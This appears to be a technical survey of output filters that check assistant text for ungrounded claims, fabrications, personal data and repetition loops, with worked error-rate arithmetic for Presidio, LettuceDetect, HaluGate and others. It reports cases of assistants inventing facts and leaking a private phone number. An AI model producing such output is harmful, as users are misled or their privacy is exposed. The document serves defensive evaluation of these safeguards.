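# Output filters for ungrounded, fabricated, personal and repetitive text in deployed assistants, and how their errors are measured

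## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter checks a language assistant's text during or after generation, then passes, blocks, masks, marks or rewrites it. Companies that run chatbots, search summaries and customer-service assistants put these filters between the model and the user because models still produce text operators do not want to deliver. The best-known filters check for violent, hateful or otherwise dangerous content. Operators also filter for more mundane faults: claims that the source documents do not support, invented facts, personal data, and passages that repeat endlessly.

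All of these filters sometimes block acceptable text and sometimes let bad text through. The published figures for both errors depend on how "bad" is defined, how much bad text the test contains and which cut-off the operator chose.

### From the model to the user

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* documents a filter in Bedrock, the service for running language models from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS. One of its examples is a bank whose assistant answers questions about fees. A customer asks what a checking account costs. Software fetches the bank's fee schedule and places it in the model's input next to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then answers that the account costs $10 a month and is free to open.

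AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes two checks that Bedrock can run on this exchange. The first covers the customer's question, and if the question fails, the customer gets a stock message. The second covers the model's answer. If the answer passes, it goes to the customer unchanged. If it fails, the customer sees either a stock message or the answer with its sensitive parts masked. The bank pays for the model's work even when the answer is replaced by a stock message.

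The text an output filter needs to read depends on the fault it checks for. A filter for personal data or repetition can work from the answer alone. A filter for unsupported claims also needs the source. Bedrock's version takes up to 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer, and uses the question to score relevance separately. For example, if the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but does not answer the question. A filter for invented facts may have no source to compare with. Bedrock's filters do not check the reasoning that some models write before their answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

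The mildest response to a fault is to mark it. Microsoft's filters have an "annotate" mode that reports a problem without removing anything. For unsupported claims, the report includes the start and end positions of the passage, so the bank's software could underline it. Masking replaces only the offending words, with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* limits masking to sensitive information. The same page describes a detect-only setting, which lets an operator study the filter's mistakes before allowing it to change real answers. Blocking discards the whole answer, while rewriting corrects it. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a medical summary names the patient as Kevin, the source gives the name as Jane, and the service returns the sentence with Jane in it.

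### Why streaming makes blocking harder

This is straightforward if the customer waits for the complete answer, but many assistants stream their text, showing it as the model produces it. Running the filter only at the end gives it the full context, but by then the customer has already read the answer. The filter can instead run at every token (the word fragments in which a model writes), but then it has very little context. For example, "The monthly fee is" is neither right nor wrong, and the first five digits of a phone number could also be the start of an order number. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two failures of streaming filters to not having the rest of the text: they block sensitive but harmless text, and they become easier to trick.

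In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose filtering one sentence at a time as a compromise. While the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer, the filter checks the text so far, and the user sees only what has passed. In tests on harmful content, which is not one of the four faults above, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

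That second figure counts a safe response as an error if the filter flags it at any point, which is the right way to count when one flag ends the answer. This standard is hard to meet because each check is another chance for a false alarm. A filter with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and ten independent checks per answer, would wrongly stop nearly 10% of good answers. Real checks on the same growing text are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the effect can still be large. On one of the test sets that Yu and colleagues used, WildGuard, an openly available filter, had an F1 (a score that combines misses and false alarms) of 95.4% on complete responses. Run sentence by sentence on the same test set, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point.

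Commercial services leave the choice to the customer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock. The default mode holds each chunk of text until it has been checked, which adds delay. The asynchronous mode sends text immediately and blocks only the chunks that follow a detected problem. It does not support masking, which would do little for a phone number already on the screen. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar pair of modes and guarantees that the stop signal in the faster one arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Many answers are shorter than that, so the bank's customer could receive the entire wrong fee before the signal arrived.

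### Four kinds of text

Ungrounded text makes a claim that the source does not support. For example, if a bank's fee schedule lists a charge of 23.99% for late credit card payments and the assistant gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge, the answer is ungrounded even though the number appears in the source.

A fabrication is an invented fact, reference or quotation, whether or not anyone supplied a source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger", a nonexistent animal supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885. When a source is supplied, a fabrication is normally ungrounded too, but not every ungrounded claim is a fabrication. The misplaced 23.99%, for example, was ungrounded but not made up. Writers often call both "hallucination", which causes a good deal of confusion.

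Personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), is text that identifies a private person or gives access to their accounts. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that in June 2025 a user asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. A filter could not have caught this error by format alone, because the company's number, which would have been the correct answer, looks like a private one. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model for masking personal data, covers eight categories: private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. What counts as private is debatable even in OpenAI's own demonstration, where the filter masks a product's launch date as a private date.

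A repetition loop is output in which the model repeats the same words or pattern without stopping. An assistant asked for ten tips on saving money might write "Set a monthly budget" as the fourth tip, again as the fifth, and so on until it reaches its length limit. Every copy may be true, grounded and harmless, so a filter that judged each sentence alone would miss the loop.

### Ungrounded is not the same as false

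The difference between unsupported and untrue text affects nearly every error rate in the field. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model writes 1998, which is true but ungrounded. Conversely, the annotators for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) needed the label "faithful but incorrect" for sentences that matched a supporting document that was itself wrong or out of date.

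A rewriting filter can turn a true answer that the source doesn't support into a false one that it does. In Microsoft's example, an assistant quotes an interest rate of 5% when the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024", and the service corrects the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the correction has replaced a true figure with an outdated one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current, because the filter checks answers only against those sources.

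Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the two criteria formally, applying each to the individual claims in an answer. An answer fails the support criterion if the reference does not entail every claim. It fails the correctness criterion only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific checkable statement, such as a date, name or number, that is untrue. The two criteria give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. Their results differ for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference does not mention.

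Answers of that last sort are common. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and used a separate category, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. One document reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader would call that supported only if they knew that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences fell into this category, while 12% had no support in either the document or outside knowledge. A filter's apparent error rate can therefore change considerably depending on whether Out-Dependent sentences are counted as supported.

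Products set this boundary differently. Bedrock's "Classic" setting lowers an answer's score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while its "Standard" setting allows for reasoning.

Correct answers can be ungrounded in large public systems too. The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of Google's search results. The Decoder reports that when Google's Gemini 3 model wrote the answers, 56% of the correct ones were ungrounded, meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them. The figure for the earlier Gemini 2 was 37%, although Gemini 3 was more accurate. A Google spokesperson replied that the study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. Oumi judged support sentence by sentence with its own detector and checked its automatic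 judges by hand, but the 56% still depends on the detector's errors and on how strictly "fully" is interpreted. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the exact percentage.

### Score, threshold and action

Most filters have the same three parts: a component that scores the text, a threshold, and an action. The operator sets the threshold and chooses the action, which the filter takes when the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

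Filters differ in whether a high score means good or bad text. Bedrock's grounding score is high for good answers, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks everything below 0.7, and raising the threshold makes the filter stricter. Its thresholds run from 0 to 0.99, because a threshold of 1 would block everything. The filter of Yu and colleagues estimates the probability that text is unsafe and blocks at or above the threshold, so raising the threshold makes it more lenient. A fixed rule, such as a pattern that matches email addresses, returns only match or no match, so it has no threshold to adjust. A general language model acting as a judge usually answers with a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", but engineers can get a finer score from the probability the model gave to that word.

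Each threshold yields one pair of error rates, the filter's operating point.

### Counting the errors

Here, "positive" means "should be stopped". A true positive is a bad text that the filter stops, and a false positive is an acceptable text that it stops. A true negative is an acceptable text that gets through, and a false negative is a bad one that gets through. The count also needs a unit, which may be a span of words, a single claim or a whole response.

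An experiment by Valjakka and colleagues supplies real numbers. They gave 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to human annotators, who found 134 of them factually wrong and 166 acceptable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with instructions to judge factual correctness, then flagged 121 of the 134 bad answers and missed 13. It also flagged 20 of the 166 good ones. These counts give the standard measures:

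- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable text that the filter wrongly flags: 20 of 166, or 12%. Specificity is one minus this rate.
- The false negative rate is the share of bad text that it misses: 13 of 134, or about 10%. Recall, or sensitivity, is one minus this rate, so about 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged text that is really bad: 121 of 141, or 86%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum: 88%.

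When GPT-5.4 was instead told to judge whether the reference supported the answer, it produced 110 false positives on the same 300 answers, a false positive rate of 66%, and missed only one bad answer. In a control experiment with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the change in criterion accounted for the difference, and making the prompt longer or more structured had no detectable effect. The 110 are errors only if the filter is meant to judge whether answers are true. In a RAG system whose operator wants nothing beyond the source, many of those answers would be correctly blocked. Results also vary between models given the same wording. With the support instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced 27 false positives on these answers, compared with 110 for GPT-5.4.

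F1 is popular because it is a single number and, as a harmonic mean, is pulled toward the lower of precision and recall. On the summaries of Ding and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3 reached a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 21.3%, which gives an ordinary average of about 56% but an F1 of 34.5%. ReDeEP, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, had a fairly similar F1 of 30.8% on the same data, with a precision of 20.1% and a recall of 66.7%. An operator would hardly regard the two as interchangeable, because DeepSeek-V3 rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the bad sentences, while ReDeEP found two thirds of them but was wrong in about four flags out of five.

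AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold. Suppose three bad answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for badness and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means that good operating points may exist, but an operator cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

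### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all text that is bad before filtering. Recall depends only on the bad texts and the false positive rate only on the good ones, so prevalence does not directly affect either. Precision depends on both, so prevalence can change it drastically.

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 answers, of which 200 are bad, and the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter catches 160 bad answers but also stops 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so only about a quarter of the answers it stops are bad. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers were bad, the same filter would stop 1,600 bad answers and 400 good ones, so 80% of the answers it stopped would be bad.

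| Out of 10,000 answers | 200 bad | 2,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers stopped | 160 | 1,600 |
| Bad answers delivered | 40 | 400 |
| Good answers stopped | 490 | 400 |
| Good answers delivered | 9,310 | 7,600 |
| Precision | 25% | 80% |
| F1 | 38% | 80% |

With prevalence *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, precision equals *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*). When bad text is rare, the second term of the denominator dominates, so the false positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. In the case with 200 bad answers, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half of the stops to be right. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is of little help here because the filter scores 94.7%, while a filter that never stopped anything would score 98%.

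Test sets usually contain a higher share of bad text than real traffic does, because researchers need enough bad examples to measure a filter's performance. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, tested filters for harmful user prompts in Taiwan. Unsafe prompts made up 7.18% of their full collection but 20% of their test set. On the test set, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 56.4%, a false positive rate of 2.6% and a precision of 84.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision at a prevalence of 7.18% would be about 63%.

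Even 7.18% may be too high, because nearly half of the unsafe prompts in the collection were variants that a language model had written on request. Among 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese assistant, annotators confirmed 48 (0.23%) as unsafe. That is a minimum, because they read only the 930 prompts that an automatic screen had selected. If 0.23% were the true prevalence and the two rates stayed the same, about one flag in twenty would be correct. Chu and colleagues report from their own deployments that false positives substantially harm the user's experience and raise maintenance costs.

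### Five views and what divides them

Engineers disagree about how to catch ungrounded, fabricated, personal and repetitive text. Some prefer fixed rules, such as patterns, check digits and exact matching, which need little compute and are predictable. Others train small detectors on labelled examples of a single fault, or prompt a large general model to judge the text, with or without a source to check it against. For repetition, there is a case for controlling generation so that the loop never starts. Some engineers would rather correct or mark doubtful text than block it, so that the user still gets an answer.

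The disagreement is largely about three questions. The first is whether published error rates still hold when a filter is used on text its developers never saw. The second is whether an operator can count the misses in live traffic, where nobody has labelled the answers that got through. The third is where to set the threshold, given that blocking a good answer and letting a bad one through often affect different people.

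## The case for fixed rules: patterns, check digits and exact matching

A fixed rule compares an answer with the source document or with something an engineer wrote in advance, such as the format of an email address or a list of forbidden phrases. Rules suit card numbers, bank account numbers and email addresses because these already have strict formats, so a filter doesn't need to learn what they look like.

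Rules also need little computation. Checking a card number takes a few additions, while a model acting as a judge has to process the whole answer and often the source as well. A rule gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same text, so an engineer can reproduce a customer's complaint, change the rule and confirm that the change worked. Engineers can also predict a rule's failures by reading it, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. For example, a pattern that allows only spaces and hyphens inside a card number will miss a number written with dots.

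Fixed length limits help when text is streamed. If a pattern matches at most 20 characters, that limit sets how much text the filter needs to hold back before showing the rest. Rules can also detect repetition by counting repeated phrases.

### How Presidio finds a card number

Presidio is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding and masking personal data. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports using it with language models for organisations that strictly control data sharing, but warns that it "isn't foolproof". According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the toolkit runs a set of recognizers, each of which detects one or more kinds of data. Some are trained models, which Presidio needs for people's names because names have no fixed format, and others use only rules.

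Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* includes the source code of the card-number recognizer. The recognizer first applies a regular expression, which is a compact way to describe a pattern of characters. The expression accepts numbers of 13 to 17 digits that begin with 1, 3, 4, 6 or any pair from 50 to 55, with an optional space or hyphen between groups. It skips 13-digit numbers that begin with 1, a format shared by computer timestamps in milliseconds. A match starts with a confidence of 0.3 because many other numbers fit the pattern.

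The second step is the Luhn check. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the card's issuer chooses so that a particular sum comes out as a multiple of ten. To test a number, the software starts from the right and doubles every second digit. If doubling gives a two-digit result, it adds those two digits together, so 6 becomes 12 and then 3. It then adds everything up. Here is the calculation for 6011 0009 9013 9424, a number that payment companies use for testing:

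| Card number | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second row adds up to 50, so the number passes. If someone mistyped the final 4 as a 5, the sum would be 51 and the number would fail.

The Luhn check is good at catching typing mistakes but much weaker at telling cards from other numbers. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the Luhn sum to a multiple of ten, so one random 16-digit number in ten passes. Presidio's pattern also restricts how the number begins. About 46% of random 16-digit numbers meet that restriction, so about 4.6% would pass both tests. Order numbers are not random, however, and if a shop uses sequential 16-digit order numbers that all begin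 with 4, one in ten will look like a valid card.

Presidio discards numbers that fail the Luhn check and raises its confidence to 1.0 for those that pass. An order number that happens to pass therefore gets full confidence even if the words "order number" appear next to it, and raising the confidence threshold won't remove the false match. To prevent this, an operator has to change the recognizer or cap its score.

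The third step, looking at nearby words, matters for data that has no check digit. Microsoft's *Example 6* uses American zip codes. Any five digits fit the pattern, so a match starts with a score of 0.01. If the word "zip" is close by, Presidio adds 0.35 and raises the total to at least 0.4. Nearby words can also mislead. Presidio's rule for US driver's licenses gives 0.01 to any run of 6 to 14 digits and treats "license" as a supporting word. By the same arithmetic, the harmless reference number in "your license renewal reference is 48291305" would score 0.4.

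Finally, Presidio removes duplicates and drops matches that score below the operator's threshold. The default threshold is 0, so Presidio returns even the 0.01 matches unless the operator raises it. Operators can also list text that Presidio should ignore, such as the bank's own helpline number.

An engineer can trace each of these steps. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* describes a log that records which pattern matched, which nearby words supported the match, and the confidence before and after each step. If customers complain that Presidio masked order numbers, an engineer can use the log to find out why.

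An engineer can find some gaps in the rules by reading them. Presidio's card pattern does not accept Mastercard numbers that begin with 2. It also stops at 17 digits, while the filter in Microsoft's commercial data-protection tools, described in *Credit card number*, covers 14 to 19. Microsoft's filter also uses the Luhn check, but it skips reserved test numbers and reports high confidence only if it finds supporting evidence within 300 characters. It should therefore be less likely than Presidio to report an order number as a card number with high confidence.

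### Harmless numbers with a sensitive shape

Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, tested a simpler set of rules. Their system sorts a company's incoming email and drafts replies. Before a draft goes any further, a guard uses only patterns and a list of phrases to search it for personal data and promises the company doesn't want to make.

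Of the 29 labelled drafts, 16 contained a violation and 13 were clean. The guard caught 11 of the 16 violations, a recall of 69%, and blocked 4 of the 13 clean drafts, a false positive rate of 31%. Its precision was 73%. A second run of the test gave the same result.

Every false block came from a harmless number in the same format as a sensitive one. The guard matched a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as card numbers, and the ticket number 123-45-6789 as a national insurance number. The misses occurred because the same content can be written in many ways. The guard missed an international bank account number in lower case and a card number with dots between the groups. It also missed "we'll guarantee" and "I assure you that you will be fully reimbursed", because neither was on its list of phrases.

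Better rules would fix some pattern-matching errors. A Luhn check would stop about nine in ten order references from being flagged as card numbers. Presidio's rule for US Social Security numbers rejects several well-known dummy numbers, including 123-45-6789, although a ticket number with less familiar digits could still cause a false alarm. Presidio also ignores capitalization by default. But its card pattern doesn't allow dots, so it would miss a card number written with them until someone added them to the pattern.

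The promises are harder to catch with a list of phrases, which works best when the wording hardly varies. An engineer can add both sentences to the list, but language models constantly vary their wording and can promise a refund in countless other ways.

The 31% and 69% do not estimate how the guard would perform in use, because Grynets and colleagues built 11 of the 29 drafts to defeat it. The other 18 were plain cases, ten with clear violations and eight clean. The researchers warn that the results show how the guard fails rather than how often. The sample is also so small that one more or one fewer false block would have moved the false positive rate by nearly eight percentage points. On real email the rate could be far lower, or higher if most replies quote a 14-digit invoice number.

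Names are also hard to filter by exact matching, because many people can share one. CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024) describes certain names that seemed to make ChatGPT malfunction, possibly because they were on a list of blocked names. Such a filter would block a harmless answer about a historian as well as a damaging claim about a living person with the same name, because it checks only the name.

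### Matching an answer's values against the source

Rules can also catch some unsupported claims. Software can check whether a number, date or name in an answer appears in the source, without interpreting the sentence around it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for values that a model extracts from documents such as invoices and insurance claims.

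The software first searches the source for the exact value the model extracted. If the formatting differs, it looks for a close match. It also checks whether the value appears near the expected label, such as "Total Due:", and whether its format and size are plausible. In an illustrative example, the exact match adds 0.30 to the score, the label 0.40, and format and size 0.15 each. If an invoice gives the total as €1,234.56 and the model extracts that figure, it scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the format and size checks pass, and the score falls to 0.30.

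The label matters for errors like the bank assistant's misplaced 23.99%, which a plain search would pass because the figure appears in the source. With the weights above, the missing label would lower the figure's score to 0.60. Whether the filter acted on that score would depend on the threshold.

Close matching lets "1234.56" match "1,234.56", but a figure with two digits swapped also agrees with the true one in six of its eight characters. If the matching is too loose, it will accept the kind of error it should catch.

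Fixed rules can also check whether figures and dates are consistent. The items on an invoice should add up to the subtotal, the subtotal and tax should add up to the total, and the invoice date should come before the due date. If a model copies the subtotal into the field for the total, the figure is in the source, but the subtotal and tax no longer add up to it.

Răduță and colleagues argue that these checks are most useful against confident, plausible inventions. A language model used as a judge may rate an invented figure as plausible for the same reasons that another model generated it, whereas a text search isn't affected by how plausible the figure sounds.

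Răduță and colleagues tested the idea on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 in which human annotators marked the passages that the source contradicted or did not support. An answer counted as bad if it had at least one such passage. They used a simplified version of the method, with exact matching, close matching and arithmetic. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on 15,090 training answers, then applied it unchanged to 2,700 other answers, 900 from each of three tasks.

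| Test answers | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 | 41.5% | 84.2% | 55.6% | 0.640 |
| Descriptions written from structured records | 65.4% | 95.2% | 77.6% | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 26.6% | 47.5% | 34.1% | 0.575 |
| Answers to questions | 20.7% | 91.2% | 33.8% | 0.569 |

The matcher had a recall of 84%, but it also flagged about 64% of the good answers. About 35% of the 2,700 answers were bad, and the matcher flagged roughly 1,900 in total, so an operator could hardly use it to block answers. Close matching and arithmetic added little, since a version that used only exact matching had an F1 of 55.1% and an AUROC of 0.627.

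Most of the descriptions written from structured records were bad, so a filter could get a high F1 on them by flagging every one. Răduță and colleagues call the matcher strong on this task, where its F1 was 77.6%. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 of 78.3% for GPT-4-turbo on the same task, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, which is about what flagging every answer would give. The matcher's AUROC of 0.667 shows that it can rank these answers somewhat better than chance, but not that it can reliably separate good from bad.

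Value matching can make both kinds of error on ordinary prose. A correct summary may round 1,987 to "nearly 2,000", which a strict search won't find. A false summary may combine the source's names and figures wrongly, and every search will still succeed. Many claims also contain no value to look up, as would be the case if the bank's assistant wrongly said that an account has no conditions.

Changing the threshold makes little difference to this. When Răduță and colleagues withheld the lowest-scoring half of the answers, the share of good answers rose from 65.1% to 76.0%, so nearly a quarter of the remaining answers were still bad.

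General language models used as judges ranked the same answers much better, with AUROCs of 0.846 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging the matcher's score with the judge's lowered these to 0.841 and 0.837. It raised average precision, which gives more weight to the answers ranked as most suspicious, by about 0.01 for each judge. Răduță and colleagues suggest instead flagging an answer when either the matcher or the judge flags it. The matcher would then need a far less sensitive threshold, or its false alarms would overwhelm the judge's decisions.

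None of this shows how well value matching works on invoices, the use it was designed for, where most values have labels and the sums can be checked. The paper's insurance case has only illustrative figures, and RAGTruth consists of prose. The case for value matching is much stronger for extracted fields than for a chatbot's ordinary answers, but even for extracted fields it rests more on the method's logic than on measured error rates.

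Vukovic and colleagues tried to extend exact lookup to prose by having a language model turn the source into a database. The model then queries the database for facts relevant to the answer and compares them with it. In one example, the answer included the statement that the source gave no average cost for adding a second floor to a house, but the query returned a typical cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. Averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks, the method had a precision of 61.7% and a recall of 88.9%. When the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers directly, precision was 48.2% and recall was 95.4%.

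The same database query always returns the same result, but a model still has to build the database, write the query and interpret the result. Vukovic and colleagues checked 150 source documents by hand and found that the conversion to a database had captured all the information in only 85% of them. The method finds more of its evidence by exact lookup than an ordinary judge does, but it loses much of the low cost and predictability that make fixed rules attractive.

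## The case for small trained detectors of unsupported claims

Engineers can train a small model to check an answer against its source by giving it thousands of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The model can recognize a paraphrase that an exact search would miss, and engineers don't have to write a rule for each kind of error.

The detector trained in *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a large improvement over value matching. It caught 78% of the bad answers in the RAGTruth test and flagged only about 10% of the good ones, whereas the matcher of Răduță and colleagues caught 84% of the bad answers but flagged 64% of the good ones.

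LettuceDetect is also fast enough to run on every response. Its two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters, which is small compared with current language models, and they check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. The detector needs only the text of the exchange, so it works with any assistant, including one the operator can reach only through another company's service, and the operator can switch assistants without replacing the filter.

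### Labelling each token of the answer

LettuceDetect is a token classifier that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. Kovács and Recski built it from ModernBERT, an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and produces a result for each token instead of writing new text. LettuceDetect joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens, so the label for a word in the answer can depend on any part of the source.

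Kovács and Recski converted RAGTruth's human annotations into a label of 0 or 1 for each answer token. They left the source and question tokens out of the training error, so the model learned to judge only the answer. The trained model gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. The software joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a span, and an answer with at least one span counts as containing unsupported text.

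One RAGTruth question is about quartiles. According to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer describes it as separating off the "highest 75%". A filter that only searches the source for the answer's values would pass this error, because "highest" and "75%" both appear there, but a token classifier can learn that the source doesn't support the combination.

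The results differ considerably between RAGTruth's three tasks. The false positive rates below follow from the precision, the recall and the share of bad answers.

| Test answers | Share bad | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 | 35% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 10% |
| Descriptions written from structured records | 64% | 90.5% | 86.7% | 17% |
| Summaries | 23% | 64.0% | 55.9% | 9% |
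| Answers to questions | 18% | 65.9% | 75.0% | 8% |

The detector's precision was highest for the descriptions, but mainly because most of them were bad. It was about twice as likely to flag a good description as a good summary. Its weak point was summaries, where it missed 44% of the bad ones.

The detector is also better at identifying answers that contain unsupported claims than at locating those claims within them. Kovács and Recski measured an F1 of 79.2% for whole answers, but 58.9% when they compared the characters the detector marked with those the annotators marked. The lower score matters mainly to operators who underline doubtful passages rather than block whole answers.

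### HaluGate and the Eiffel Tower

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, built a filter called HaluGate around a token classifier of this kind. In its main example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The assistant looks the tower up in a database, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters. The assistant then answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall.

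HaluGate first uses a small classifier called Sentinel to check whether a prompt asks for facts, because a poem has no facts to check and a token classifier might flag its inventions as unsupported. vLLM puts the share of such non-factual requests at about 35%. Sentinel takes about 12 milliseconds and classified 96.4% of validation prompts correctly. vLLM does not report how the remaining 3.6% divides between the two possible errors. Sending a poem to the detector wastes some time and may cause a false alarm, while skipping a factual question leaves the answer unchecked.

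The Eiffel Tower question calls for a factual answer, so the token classifier takes the database entry, the question and the answer as input. HaluGate's default threshold is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for LettuceDetect, so it flags a token only at higher confidence. Here "1950" and "500 meters" exceed the threshold and become two spans.

An entailment model then compares each span with the database entry. If the entry supports the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. If the entry neither supports nor contradicts the span, HaluGate reports it as unverifiable, with medium severity. Both spans in the example contradict the entry, so HaluGate reports two high-severity errors, and the operator's settings determine whether it marks or blocks the answer.

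The median delay is 76 milliseconds: 12 for Sentinel, 1 to extract the database entry, 45 for the token labels and 18 for the entailment step. vLLM also gives a 99th percentile of 162 milliseconds, which is the sum of the four steps' 99th percentiles. The true figure is probably lower, since the steps are unlikely to all be slow on the same request. Either delay is small next to the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM estimates a large model needs to write its answer. Both delays are for short sources, however. The token labels alone take about 125 milliseconds with a source of 4,000 tokens and about 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

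HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. The token classifier alone has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the unsupported text, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Its F1 is close to LettuceDetect's result for marked characters, but isn't comparable to LettuceDetect's 79.2%, which is for whole answers.

The entailment step can remove false alarms, but it can't find anything that the token classifier missed. LettuceDetect's recall for marked characters was 54%, so even an entailment step that removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag would raise F1 only to about 70%. vLLM gives no error rates for the complete chain, so how much the step helps in practice is unknown.

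### Sources that are too long to read

A detector can miss an error because the relevant part of the source doesn't fit into its input. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 337 answers about documents averaging about 17,500 tokens, after inserting unsupported passages into half of the answers. A detector limited to about 8,000 tokens cut off part of the text in 95% of cases, and its recall was 6%.

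Liu and colleagues trained another encoder to read up to 32,000 tokens, which raised recall to 55%. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed nearly half of the errors, and its F1 of 50% implies a precision of about 46%. It took 63 milliseconds per answer with 24,000 tokens of input. On RAGTruth, where the longest text has only 2,632 tokens, it did slightly worse than LettuceDetect, with an F1 of 77.0% for whole answers.

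Training also affects how a detector's errors divide between missed unsupported tokens and false alarms. Unsupported tokens are fairly rare, so an engineer might give them extra weight in training. When Liu and colleagues tried this, recall rose but precision fell sharply. They went back to ordinary training because false alarms are harmful in a deployed assistant.

### Asking whether the source supports a sentence

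A source entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the sentence. HaluGate uses an entailment model only to review flags, but such a model can also serve as the whole detector. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained one that scores each sentence of an answer against each source document. A sentence counts as supported if its highest score is above 0.5.

Detection is difficult because one sentence can contain several facts. In one example summary from the paper, airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees only about labor and accepts the excuse about weather. Most of the sentence is supported, so a model that judged it by general resemblance to the source would probably miss the error.

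Tang, Laban and Durrett created training examples that require a model to check every fact in a claim. They had GPT-3.5 split a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when taken together. For example, "the fee rose in 2024" follows from "the fee rose in the year Chen took over" and "Chen took over in 2024", but from neither alone. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others with one sentence left out. A document missing a needed sentence looks almost the same as the original but no longer supports the claim.

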